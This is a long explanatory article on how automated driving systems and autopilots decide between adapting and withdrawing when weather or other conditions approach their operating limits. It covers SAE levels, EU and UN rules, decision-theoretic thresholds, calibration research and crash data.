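# When an AI System Should Stop Acting Because of Its Surroundings: Operating Limits in Automated Driving and Aviation

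## Carrying on, adapting or stopping: the three responses to bad conditions

Automated vehicles and aircraft autopilots work within stated limits. Engineers design and test each system for certain places, weather, light and traffic, and nobody has shown that it is safe outside them. When fog, floodwater or a dead traffic light pushes conditions near or past those limits, the system can carry on unchanged, adapt or withdraw. Adapting means staying active but changing speeds, margins or decision thresholds. Withdrawing means stopping the task, or not starting it, because of the conditions.

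Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 80 km/h on a country road as fog thickens. Its software needs half a second to react, and the car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, a cautious figure for a wet surface. Its stopping distance is v·t + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, or about 73 metres. The sensors reach well beyond that in clear air, but the fog cuts their range to 50 metres. If the car does not slow down for the fog, it would hit a van stalled in its lane at nearly 50 km/h, despite braking.

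Adaptation restores the margin. At 65 km/h the same car can stop within 50 metres, and if the range shrinks to 20 metres it has to slow to about 39 km/h. The software can also leave a larger gap to the vehicle ahead and brake on weaker evidence. In clear air it may wait until a faint shape is almost certainly an object, but in fog it may brake when it is much less sure, which causes more unnecessary stops. If the system withdraws instead, the car pulls over and waits, a person takes over the driving, or, if the fog came before the trip, the car stays in the depot.

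In fog, adapting and stopping can look identical to a bystander for the first few seconds, because a car that is about to pull over also slows down. If the fog never lifted, the car that adapted would still reach its destination, though late, while the car that stopped would stay where it was until somebody else drove it.

Researchers at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, studied how an automated car should respond when rain makes its following distance unsafe. German learner drivers are taught to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, and most people widen it by instinct when it starts to rain. An automated car keeps whatever gap its safety model prescribes. When its software switches to wet-road settings, a gap that was safe a second earlier becomes too short, even though no vehicle has done anything unusual. The car can drop back, but this takes time, and the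 car in front may brake hard meanwhile. The researchers therefore consider whether the braking now available would still prevent a rear-end collision, and how long the car needs to become safe again. They use a threshold for each to determine whether the car keeps driving while it widens the gap or makes an emergency stop.

### Who has to act at the limit

The usual vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard usually called J3016 and published by SAE International, an association of vehicle engineers. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can do the whole task of driving on a sustained basis without a person supervising. That task covers steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not deciding whether, when and where to travel.

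The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed a system for, including region, road type, weather, time of day and traffic. An operating limit is one boundary of that set, such as a minimum visibility. Fraunhofer's researchers treat clear weather and snow as separate ODDs, but in SAE's usage a system has a single ODD with many variables. The system works as designed only while all of them are within bounds.

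When the vehicle leaves its ODD or a relevant part fails, the fallback is either a person who drives on or a manoeuvre that ends in a minimal risk condition. SAE defines this as a "stable, stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. An earlier edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), accepted any condition that reduced the risk of a crash, whether or not the vehicle had stopped. BSI, the British standards body, made the same change between January and June 2020, according to the version history in its *Minimal risk condition* (2023). Under the newer wording, a car that crawls through fog with its hazard lights on has adapted but has not reached a minimal risk condition.

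The definitions require the car to stop but do not specify where. New UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition" for this stopped state. According to the summary of draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, and it may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking space. A UN forum approved the rules in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulation for vehicle approvals is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

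SAE sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. In bad weather, the difference between Levels 2, 3 and 4 is who must act when conditions exceed the limits.

At Level 2, the driver must both notice bad conditions, such as fog, and respond to them. The system steers and controls speed, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. SAE calls this driver support and reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Level 3 and above.

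At Level 3, the ADS monitors its own limits and, when it is about to exceed one, sends a request to take over to a "fallback-ready user". This person need not have been watching the road but must be able to respond. The ADS keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes control.

At Level 4, the ADS brings the car to a minimal risk condition by itself if nobody takes the wheel or if there is no wheel. Robotaxis that carry only passengers belong to this level. Some Level 3 cars can also pull over unaided, but they are not guaranteed to. SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), gave the example of a failure on a bridge without shoulders, where such a car may have nowhere to go. *The UN GTR for ADS*, from the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes a similar main division in the UN rules, between systems that need a fallback user and systems that do not.

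More capable automation can handle a wider range of conditions, but even a Level 5 system, which has no ODD restrictions, would sometimes have to stop. SAE's definition requires it to cope only with conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage. In a white-out snowstorm, on glare ice or on a flooded road, it would pull over and wait, as human drivers would.

### Doubtful inputs and broken parts

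A system that declines to answer one doubtful question has not withdrawn. Image-recognition software may return "unknown" for a grey shape in the fog while the rest of the system goes on driving and treats the shape as an obstacle. SAE International describes a driverless car that stops for an object in its lane that looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The car stood still for a moment, but the ADS remained in charge of the driving task and completed the trip. What it gave up was a single judgement. (A long run of such judgements within a few minutes is another matter, and may be a sign that the conditions themselves have gone bad.)

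Shutting down because a part has failed is harder to distinguish from withdrawal, since the car does the same thing in both cases. SAE names two triggers for fallback, a system failure and an exit from the ODD, and their symptoms can be identical. In its examples, a system may be unable to find the lane markings reliably either because a camera is defective or because the markings are obscured.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU, distinguishes two kinds of hazard. "Functional safety" concerns hazards caused by malfunctions. "Operational safety" concerns hazards that arise without a fault in the system, such as those from fog, rain, shadows or sunlight. The performance requirements follow the same division, with one chapter on the boundaries of the operational design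 domain (ODD) and another on failures.

The distinction matters in practice. The Commission requires an ADS to diagnose its own faults, and a hardware test can find a dead radar, but it will find nothing wrong in fog because every component is working as designed. Hawkins's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, traces operating limits to two sources. The sensors or the software behind them may not interpret the scene well enough, as when low sun shines into a camera at an angle. Or the vehicle may not be able to act reliably on that interpretation. On ice, for example, the stopping distance grows however well the car detects its surroundings. Repairs won't help in either case, because nothing has broken down. The remedy is to wait, go elsewhere or let something else do the job.

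### How EU law puts slowing and stopping under one heading

The same EU regulation also uses one term, "control strategy", for both adaptation and withdrawal. The European Commission defines it as a strategy "to ensure robust and safe operation of the ADS" in response to particular conditions. These conditions include the road surface, adverse weather, an imminent collision, a failure and the approach of an ODD boundary. The responses include lowering the maximum speed, bringing the car to a standstill, avoiding a collision and having a remote operator intervene.

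A manufacturer can therefore declare a control strategy for heavy rain without saying whether the car will slow down or stop. A robotaxi in San Antonio that detected floodwater and slowed down but did not stop had a control strategy in this sense.

The breadth has some merit. The same software has to choose among these responses, sometimes within seconds, so an approval authority has good reason to examine them together. The Commission also distinguishes between them in the technical annex. It lists lower speed in rain or snow as part of ordinary driving, but requires the ADS to carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends with the vehicle at rest, at the boundary of the ODD.

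The rules clearly require the car to stop past the limit, but the Commission lets the manufacturer decide where that limit is. On a flooded street, the car must stop if the manufacturer has placed such streets outside the ODD, but slowing down satisfies this part of the rules if they are inside it. The Commission's March 2026 amendment to the regulation did not change the definition of "control strategy".

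### From aircraft limitations to the ODD

Aviation had operating limits before driving did. An airliner's flight manual, which a regulator approves, sets limits such as maximum speeds, weights and altitudes, and the crew must keep within them. For cars, the law mostly left drivers to judge the conditions themselves, an arrangement that stops working once software does the driving.

In September 2016 the US Department of Transportation, in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy, asked manufacturers to state the ODD of each automated system. In the same month SAE International made ODD its preferred term in the second edition of J3016. The first edition, published in 2014, had used "driving mode", meaning a type of driving such as merging onto an expressway or creeping along in a traffic jam. A car cruising on an expressway is in the same driving mode in sunshine and in thick fog. An ODD can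 also include weather, daylight, speed and location. By 2021 SAE was advising against the term "driving mode" because it considered the term imprecise and thought it left out many of the conditions that matter. By then J3016 had become the de facto global standard because the federal policy used its levels, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

### Before starting, while driving, before resuming

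The decision to withdraw can fall at different times, and the evidence it needs changes with the time.

The European Commission requires that an ADS be able to determine before a trip whether the conditions for activating it hold. SAE adds a human check, because a driver or dispatcher decides whether to engage the system. The choice whether to travel lies outside the driving task, so a car can stay in the depot either because the software does not permit activation or because the company does not send the car out. Flight crews face a similar check before an automatic landing. For cars, withdrawing is easiest before the trip, because the vehicle is already parked and nobody has to find a safe place to stop in moving traffic.

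During the trip, stopping brings its own risks, and a bad reading may last only a moment, so SAE International does not treat every brief change in the weather as an exit from the ODD. In its example, a Level 3 highway system that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have faded. It adapts by steering by its digital map and the vehicle ahead until the lines return. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system asks the person on board to take over. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the March amendment, has a similar provision for cars that park themselves. If a positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area and the system then confirms that it is inside, the trip may continue at once. Neither text sets a maximum duration for a brief interruption. The Commission does require an ADS to anticipate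 exits from its ODD, which gives it some time to respond.

A moving car may continue until there is evidence that it should stop, but once stopped it needs evidence that it may resume. Under the 2022 regulation, a vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause of the stop is no longer present. This confirmation can come from the system's self-checks, an on-board or remote operator, or both, so a human decision is not always required. A self-check suits a failed part, but a car that stopped for fog can pass every hardware check while the fog is still there, so confirmation has to come from a new measurement of the air.

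## When stopping is better than adapting

The car in the fog regained its safety margin by slowing from 80 to 65 km/h, which cost its passengers a few minutes. In thicker fog it would have to crawl, and at some point parking would be the better choice. Decision theory gives a rule for finding that point: withdraw when the lowest expected loss that adaptation can reach in the present conditions exceeds the cost of standing down. In symbols, the system should withdraw if

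min over θ of E[L | θ, w] > C(w)

Here w stands for the conditions, θ for the settings the system can change (speed, gaps, thresholds), L for the loss from crashes, needless braking and delay, and C for the loss from standing down. C includes the missed trip and the risks of whatever replaces the car, so it is rarely zero.

The left-hand side uses the best settings for the weather, even if the car is currently using others. A car whose clear-weather settings fail in rain may only need different ones, and a company that forgets this will park cars that could have slowed down instead. The opposite mistake is to compare the adapted car only with the unadapted one, since both may do worse than a parked car.

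### A detector in rain and in a cloudburst

A hypothetical hazard detector gives every shape ahead of a car a score. The scores of harmless shapes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores of real hazards follow the same distribution shifted up by d, so d measures how well the sensors can tell hazards from harmless shapes. One shape in a hundred is a hazard. Missing a hazard counts as a loss of 1,000 units, braking for nothing as a loss of 1, and standing down as a loss of 0.8 for each shape the car would otherwise have had to judge.

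The car brakes when the score exceeds a threshold t. Braking has the lower expected loss if 1,000 times the probability of a hazard is greater than the probability that the shape is harmless. For these two curves, this is true when the score is above t = d/2 − 2.31/d, where 2.31 is the negative natural logarithm of 0.99/10. The average loss per shape is 10·Φ(t − d) + 0.99·(1 − Φ(t)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The first term is the loss from missed hazards, and the second is the loss from needless braking.

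| Weather | d | Loss with the clear-weather threshold | Best threshold | Harmless shapes that trigger braking at the best threshold | Loss at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 0.13 | 1.42 | 8% | 0.13 |
| Rain | 2 | 2.89 | −0.16 | 56% | 0.71 |
| Cloudburst | 0.5 | 8.29 | −4.38 | over 99.99% | 0.99 |

With its old threshold, the car would miss 28% of hazards in the rain. Lowering the threshold cuts that to under 2% but makes the car brake for more than half of all harmless shapes. The resulting loss is 0.71, still below the 0.8 for standing down, so the car should adapt and keep driving.

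In the cloudburst, adaptation again helps a great deal, cutting the loss from 8.29 to 0.99, but it does so by making the car brake at practically everything. A car that ignored its sensors and braked at every shape would do just as well, so the detector no longer contributes anything. Parking the car is better, with a loss of 0.8. The losses from adapting and parking are equal at a d of about 1.8, only slightly worse than rain, and an engineer who accepted these numbers would put the operating limit there.

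The numbers warrant some caution because small changes to them move the limit a long way. If standing down carried a loss of 0.5, the car should park in the rain as well. If that loss were above 0.99, the car should never park, because braking at everything would always carry a smaller one. Making the loss from a missed hazard ten times as large raises the lowest achievable loss in rain to 0.94, which again favours parking. The example also leaves out speed. A real car slows down in heavy rain, which makes a collision less severe and gives the sensors more time to observe each shape.

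Real detectors face the same trade-off between misses and false alarms. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor (2026) took a standard camera-based detector and, without retraining it, set a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather so that it would miss at most 20% of objects. On a collection of bad-weather road photographs, a single threshold for all conditions missed more than 20% of objects in fog, while the separate thresholds stayed within the limit in every condition. Keeping misses within the limit led to false alarms, which ranged from 1.6 to 117 per image across the conditions in this collection and a second, larger one.

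Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid one miss. Taylor calls this number λ and keeps a detection if its probability of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). In the invented example λ is 1,000, so the car brakes for anything with a hazard probability above about 0.1%. A false detection in one image doesn't by itself cause a needless stop, because driving software compares successive images and can usually check other sensors. But software that has to dismiss 117 false detections per image is getting close to the bottom row of the table.

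Simulations provide some evidence of overcautious driving, but it is thin. *Safe2Drive* (2026) tests driving models in 100 simulated scenarios. One model, LEAD, which uses radar and lidar (ranging by laser), got stuck on 39% of its routes in a foggy dusk and 32% in clear daylight. *Safe2Drive* attributes the difference to hesitation, but with the scenarios divided among three kinds of weather, the difference is about two routes. LEAD also got stuck least often on stormy nights, which one would expect to be harder.

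### When the car may have misjudged the weather

So far we have assumed that the car correctly distinguishes rain from a cloudburst. If it mistakenly uses its rain settings in a cloudburst, with a threshold of −0.16, it misses about a quarter of all hazards, and the loss is about 3.1 per shape.

Let q be the probability that what looks like ordinary rain is a cloudburst. Driving on with rain settings has an expected loss of (1 − q)·0.71 + q·3.1, which exceeds the 0.8 expected loss from stopping when q is above roughly 4%. A car that assigns a 95% probability to ordinary rain should therefore stop, even though ordinary rain is within its limits.

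The break-even probability is only 3.7% because driving saves just 0.09 per shape compared with parking if the car is right about the rain, but loses 2.3, about 26 times as much, if it is wrong. Lowering the threshold a little further to guard against a cloudburst raises the break-even probability only to 4.0%. The car could tolerate much more doubt in clear weather, where driving saves 0.67 per shape. Near the limit, it needs to be nearly certain which side it is on, but heavy rain is also when its sensors are least able to determine that.

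This is a reason to set operating limits somewhat short of the point where adapting and stopping would do equal harm. The size of that margin depends on how well the car can measure the weather.

### Chow's rule and the single input

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer, with a penalty for declining, comes from automatic reading. Chow (1957) treated recognizing printed characters as a statistical inference problem and assigned weights to errors, correct readings and rejections (where the machine gives no reading). His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rejection rule and derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

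The simplest form of the rule applies to a yes-or-no question, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one and c for a rejection. Under the rule as stated in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the machine answers yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and rejects the input if it falls between them. With c = 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to a yes, so it is enough to establish that the probability is above 0.8. If c exceeds 0.5, the rejection range disappears, because guessing always has a lower expected penalty than rejecting.

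Like Chow's rule, the withdrawal rule compares the loss from the best available action with the loss from not acting. Chow's rule, however, makes this comparison separately for each input. Suppose the car in the rain could decline to judge a shape, at a loss of 0.8 units each time. It would then decline every shape with a hazard probability between 0.08% and 20%, about 60% of all shapes, and its average loss would fall from 0.71 to 0.60. In this calculation, declining those shapes is better than either driving on or parking.

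A car cannot refuse a single grey shape, because it cannot park for one and rejoin the traffic for the next. Refusing a single input works when the rest of the task can continue without it, as with the empty bag that a remote assistant identified. The figure of 0.8 per shape applies only to a car that stays parked for all of them.

In the cloudburst, Chow's rule would refuse to classify all but about one shape in a million, so deciding input by input has the same result as parking.

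Theorists now treat the two kinds of refusal as separate problems. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) contrasts selective classification, which rejects individual inputs, with a newer framework called "testable distribution shift", which lets a system reject a whole set of new conditions at once. Its survey of earlier results explains that if conditions can change in arbitrary ways, nobody can guarantee a system's performance without either assuming something about the change or letting the system decline to act in some cases.

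### Confidence scores in unfamiliar weather

Chow's rule assumes that the machine has the true probabilities. Real software estimates them from data, and the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is not appropriate for estimated scores. For example, if the software in the car in the cloudburst still reports 99% confidence with water streaming over the lens, a confidence threshold below 99% will not make the car stop.

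A detector is well calibrated when its confidence matches its results. For example, about one in ten of the shapes it rates as 10% likely to be hazards will be hazards. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. An error of 0.2 means the confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

A model that is well calibrated on familiar images may be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar ones. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) presents a large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods under changed inputs. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), the comparison found that calibration deteriorated even where accuracy partly held up.

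Later studies have found much the same. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested classifiers that can decline to answer, using small photographs with five levels of artificial corruption. As the corruption increased, the classifiers got worse at choosing which images to decline and became "over-confidently wrong". Chow's rule does not protect against this, because the errors that matter most come with high confidence.

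*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines natural changes, such as a new hospital scanner or a different population, because artificial corruption may not represent real change well. It covers 420 classifiers trained on eight tasks. Averaging several models improved calibration, and so did starting from a large pretrained model. Recent methods designed for changed inputs were not reliably better than simpler corrections. Better calibration on changed inputs also often came with worse calibration on familiar ones, which would be a drawback for a car that drives mostly in clear weather. None of the tasks involved driving, so the results are stronger evidence about calibration under changed inputs in general than about driving in fog.

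The most direct evidence on weather comes from *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), which compared detectors for driving. Calibration error depended heavily on the detector's design. It was low in every condition for YOLO detectors, which find objects in a single pass over the image. For Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, it rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. For DETR, which uses the transformer architecture, it rose from 0.44 in daylight to 0.58 at night, though DETR's confidence was already of little use in daylight.

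The YOLO result shows that bad weather doesn't always ruin calibration, but a low average calibration error is limited reassurance. The car in the example brakes at a hazard probability of 0.1%, so it needs to distinguish 0.05% from 0.5%, and an average over all confidence levels gives almost no information about that range. A detector can also fail to give a faint pedestrian any score, which leaves no confidence value to calibrate.

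Fog is a further difficulty because it removes information, whereas most tests distort it. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested removal by giving Google's Gemini model a third of the usual frames from a video and asking questions about the content. Gemini's confidence changed only modestly. Answering questions about videos is very different from driving, but a car in fog needs the response that was mostly missing in this test, a drop in confidence when there is less to see.

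Training methods continue to improve. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a 40% cut in calibration error on tissue images from an unfamiliar hospital. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower error than most rival methods at every level of image corruption. Such gains would let a car drive closer to its limit, but it would still need a limit on the weather itself, which it can check without relying on the detector's confidence scores. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* similarly recommends that systems which decline doubtful inputs also have safeguards such as a separate check for changed conditions.

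### The person who drives instead

The example set the penalty for standing down at 0.8 in all weather. This is too simple and favours stopping, because a person who takes over the trip drives through the same cloudburst, and people also crash more in bad weather.

*Precipitation and fatal motor vehicle crashes* matched weather radar to 125,012 fatal crashes across the continental United States over six years and found that the risk of a fatal crash was about 34% higher while rain or snow was falling. The risk was 1.27 times the dry-weather level in light precipitation and 2.46 times in heavy, according to NCICS, a climate research institute in North Carolina. *Rainfall and Road Safety in Texas*, which compared matched periods from 2006 to 2021, found an average increase of 38% for crashes in general during rain, though those crashes were less severe. A Finnish study summarised by SWOV, the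 Dutch road safety institute, however, found hardly any increase in rain but more than a doubling in snow.

These figures can reverse the answer in the example. Suppose that part of the 0.8 is the crash risk of a human replacement, and that heavy rain multiplies this part by 2.46. If that part is more than about a sixth of the 0.8, the loss from standing down in the cloudburst exceeds 0.99, and under the rule the car should keep going. This is an odd result for a car that brakes at everything and so barely moves. It arises partly because the example counts a needless stop as a loss of one unit in all weather, although braking hard with traffic behind is surely more dangerous on a wet road than on a dry one.

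The objection is strongest when a person drives instead. A robotaxi passenger can often wait twenty minutes for a cloudburst to pass, in which case nobody drives through it. Someone is more likely to drive if snow lasts all day, or if the car is private and its owner has a licence and wants to get home.

Waymo, the robotaxi company, reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million driverless miles to June 2026, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. If rain raises human drivers' risk by 38%, Waymo's cars would have to become nearly eight times as dangerous in rain as they are on average before a human was the safer choice. The margin is smaller in an independent comparison. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human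 drivers. On those figures, with the same 38% increase for human drivers, the cars would have to become a little over four times as dangerous.

Either margin looks comfortable for light rain but may be too small for floodwater. A condition that the software misreads could raise the risk by far more than a factor of eight, and the cars in a fleet can all make the same mistake because they run the same software.

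### What the crash records show by weather and light

Determining whether automated cars crash more often than human-driven cars in the same weather would require crash counts and mileage for both, but the mileage is missing. Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, instead compared the circumstances of crashes. They matched each of 548 Californian crashes of automated cars with five crashes of human-driven cars on the same type of road, at or near the same place, and at a similar time and day of the week. The odds ratio for rain, for automated relative to human-driven crashes, was 0.335 (95% confidence interval 0.195 to 0.577). For dawn or dusk, it was 5.25 (2.55 to 10.79).

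Abdel-Aty and Ding's study compares only crashes, so it cannot establish that automated cars crash 5.25 times as often in twilight, although their abstract presents the result that way. Similarly, the odds ratio of 0.335 for rain means that rain was less common among the automated cars' crashes than among the matched human drivers' crashes. That could be because automated cars drove more safely in rain or because they drove less in it. If a test fleet drove 2% of its miles in rain and human drivers drove 6% of theirs, with the same risk per mile in each kind of weather, the odds ratio would be 0.32. Test operators had good reason to keep their cars off the road in rain. Abdel-Aty and Ding write in their methods section that the difference in exposure rules out a direct comparison.

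The twilight effect may be real, since low sun does dazzle cameras, but 5.25 is not a good estimate of its size. In the study's unmatched data, which also include cars with driver assistance, dawn and dusk account for a smaller share of the automated vehicles' crashes (3.5%) than of the human drivers' (4.9%), the opposite of the matched result. Once the crashes are matched on time of day, much of the remaining difference in light may come from the season, or from how company and police reports record it.

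Such results depend on how the study is designed. In a later study, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the mix of crash types in federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of human crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless cars' crashes as of the human crashes. Abdel-Aty and Ding, however, had found that automated cars' crashes were nearly twice as likely as human drivers' crashes to involve turning. Jang does not try to reconcile the two findings, and points out that comparing crash types cannot show whether automated or human drivers crash more often.

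Teoh and colleagues had the total mileage for Waymo's cars, about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, but no breakdown by weather. In their data, 3.1% of Waymo's crashes (two of 64) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The shares in the dark were 41% for Waymo and 27% for human drivers. They warn against reading either comparison as a difference in risk.

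Waymo's newer and much larger record doesn't close the gap. Waymo accounts for weather only indirectly, by comparing its cars with human drivers in the same places, and says that its cities get no appreciable snow. The record also has no data from weather that the company judged too bad to drive in, because the fleet adds no miles and no crashes on days when it stays in the depot. An 82% reduction in injury crashes is good evidence for the whole arrangement, including the decisions to stop, but it doesn't show how safe the cars would have been without those decisions.

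Time of day is the only condition for which researchers have mileage for both human drivers and driverless cars. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and other Waymo researchers, used traffic data to estimate when people drive and compared their crash rates with those from 127 million driverless miles. Human crash rates peaked between midnight and 4 am, at two to five times the average on weekdays and up to six times at weekends. Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in every period. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) estimates that the cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, with 189 of the avoided crashes between 8 pm and 4 am.

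Those hours are dark, but they are also when people drive drunk or tired, so the figures don't isolate the effect of light. They are still relevant to the risk of withdrawing a robotaxi. If it stops service at two in the morning, a driver from the most dangerous group on the road may make the trip instead, whereas at noon the replacement driver is probably sober and awake. The same fog could therefore justify parking the fleet at noon but keeping it on the road, at lower speed, at night.

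## How operating limits are written for automated cars

Once a company has worked out when its cars should stop, it must write those limits in terms that a car can check. "Thick fog" is too vague, but "visibility below 50 metres" works if the car can estimate visibility. The international standard for writing such limits is ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), which engineers usually call ISO 34503. It applies mainly to Level 3 and Level 4 systems.

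The ISO standard's list of conditions comes from PAS 1883, a specification from BSI. ASAM is an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for vehicle testing. It says that ISO uses the British taxonomy and adds a format for stating operating limits with it. ASAM's OpenODD project aims to make these statements readable by software, so that an engineer could automatically check whether a simulated test falls inside the limits.

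ISO sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, and gives them equal importance. Scenery is whatever stays in one place, such as lanes, junctions and road signs. Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they change state without changing location, so a traffic light knocked out by a storm is still a scenery condition. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, light, airborne particles (such as fog or dust) and the car's data connection. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the car itself, including its speed.

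Whoever writes an ODD has to give an objective measure for each condition, such as millimetres per hour for rain or lux for light. Even then a number can be ambiguous. A rainfall limit, for example, also needs an averaging period. If 1 mm of rain falls in five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the rate is 12 mm/h over the five minutes but 1 mm/h over the hour. A car with a limit of 2.5 mm/h would be outside its ODD by the first measure and inside it by the second.

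Under ISO's conventions, listing a general condition in an ODD permits every form of it, so an ODD that lists rain without a limit includes cloudbursts. If a system can handle only light rain, ISO recommends stating the limit, and gives less than 2.5 mm/h as an example. Listing a zone likewise includes everything inside it. If a robotaxi company lists a whole district, it declares its cars fit to use an underpass there that floods every autumn, unless it explicitly excludes the underpass.

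Limits can depend on one another. In another of ISO's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. If rain starts while the car is doing 60 km/h, it can return to its ODD by slowing down, and it has to withdraw only if no permitted speed is left. A limit can also include a duration, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. SAE and the European Commission both tolerate brief interruptions without setting a maximum length, but a manufacturer can set one by including a duration in the limit.

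### A sample ODD and two wet streets

An ODD for an imaginary robotaxi might look like this:

| Group | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | Mapped streets of the city centre, except the river underpass |
| Scenery | Slope | At most 10% |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | At most 2.5 mm/h, averaged over five minutes |
| Environmental conditions | Snow | None |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 50 m |
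| Environmental conditions | Light | At least 5 lux at road level, about as bright as a lit side street |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | At most 60 km/h |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic | Motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but no trams |

The table has no line for wind, so the car may drive in a hurricane if the ODD permits whatever it does not mention, and may not drive even in a breeze if the ODD forbids whatever it does not mention. To prevent this, ASAM requires a sharp boundary for every condition in the underlying list, so that nobody can leave wind out by accident. PAS 1883 acknowledges that the list will always have gaps, so an ODD can be complete only relative to the list.

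At noon, rain is falling at 6 mm/h on a level street with 300 metres of visibility. The rain exceeds the robotaxi's limit, so the car is outside its ODD. With the half-second reaction time and cautious wet-road braking of 4 metres per second squared used earlier, it could stop from 60 km/h in 43 metres, far less than the visibility. Somebody watching from the pavement would see no reason for the car to stop, but the rain limit may still be sensible because spray can interfere with sensors, which the stopping distance does not take into account.

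That evening the same car drives at 60 km/h down a lit street with a 9% slope. Rain is falling at 2.3 mm/h and visibility is 51 metres. Every value is within its limit, but the slope reduces the car's braking deceleration by about 0.9 metres per second squared, so the car needs 53 metres to stop. If a broken-down van comes into view 51 metres ahead, the car will hit it at a little over 10 km/h.

The danger arises only when the fog, the wet road and the slope coincide. On a wet, level street in the same fog, the car could stop in 43 metres. On the same slope in fog but with a dry road, where it brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it would need 42 metres. On the wet slope in clear air, it would need 53 metres but could see much further than that. Checking each line of the table separately cannot reveal the danger of all three conditions together.

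The manufacturer could raise the minimum visibility to 55 metres, which is enough even on a wet 10% slope. That would also keep the car off dry, level streets when visibility is between 50 and 55 metres, although it needs only 36 metres to stop there. A conditional limit, such as a maximum speed of 50 km/h on wet slopes steeper than 5%, would restrict the car less and still let it stop on the evening street in 38 metres. The manufacturer could also require that the stopping distance never exceed the visibility. This limit covers every combination of slope, grip and fog, but it depends on the car's own estimate of grip, which is hard to make before the car brakes.

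Testing doesn't easily find such combinations either. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, far too many for a test track. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the European Commission's research centre, reproduces the EU's requirement that the pass and fail criteria work for all safety-relevant combinations that may occur within the approved conditions, not only for the tested ones. The approval authority picks the combinations to test, so it would have to think of the wet slope in fog to include it. For untested conditions, the manufacturer has to demonstrate that the car remains under safe control.

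### What the law requires at the boundary

EU law sets no numerical weather limits for driverless cars. The European Commission lists, without figures, conditions that the automated driving system must recognise, including rain and snow, fog and mist, light intensity, time of day, lane markings and road category. Wind, ice, standing water and failed traffic lights are not on the list, but it is open-ended, so manufacturers can add them. Manufacturers must in any case document how the car stays safe when ice, water or bad weather affects its performance.

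Once the car reaches a boundary, it has to warn any on-board or remote operator and stop in the safest possible place, aiming to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. ISO is more permissive. When an exit from the ODD is imminent, the system may stop, ask a person to take over or switch to a degraded mode with lower performance. This difference matters less because a manufacturer can write the degraded mode into the ODD, as in the example of 40 km/h in rain.

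The amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 left these boundary rules unchanged and added separate ones for cars that park themselves. The European Commission caps the speed of these cars at 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to choose a speed within that limit that suits the car park. A parking system must also stop immediately if it detects misuse or damage to the car. The operating manual must set out a process for assessing planned changes to the ODD, such as the closure of a ramp for building work.

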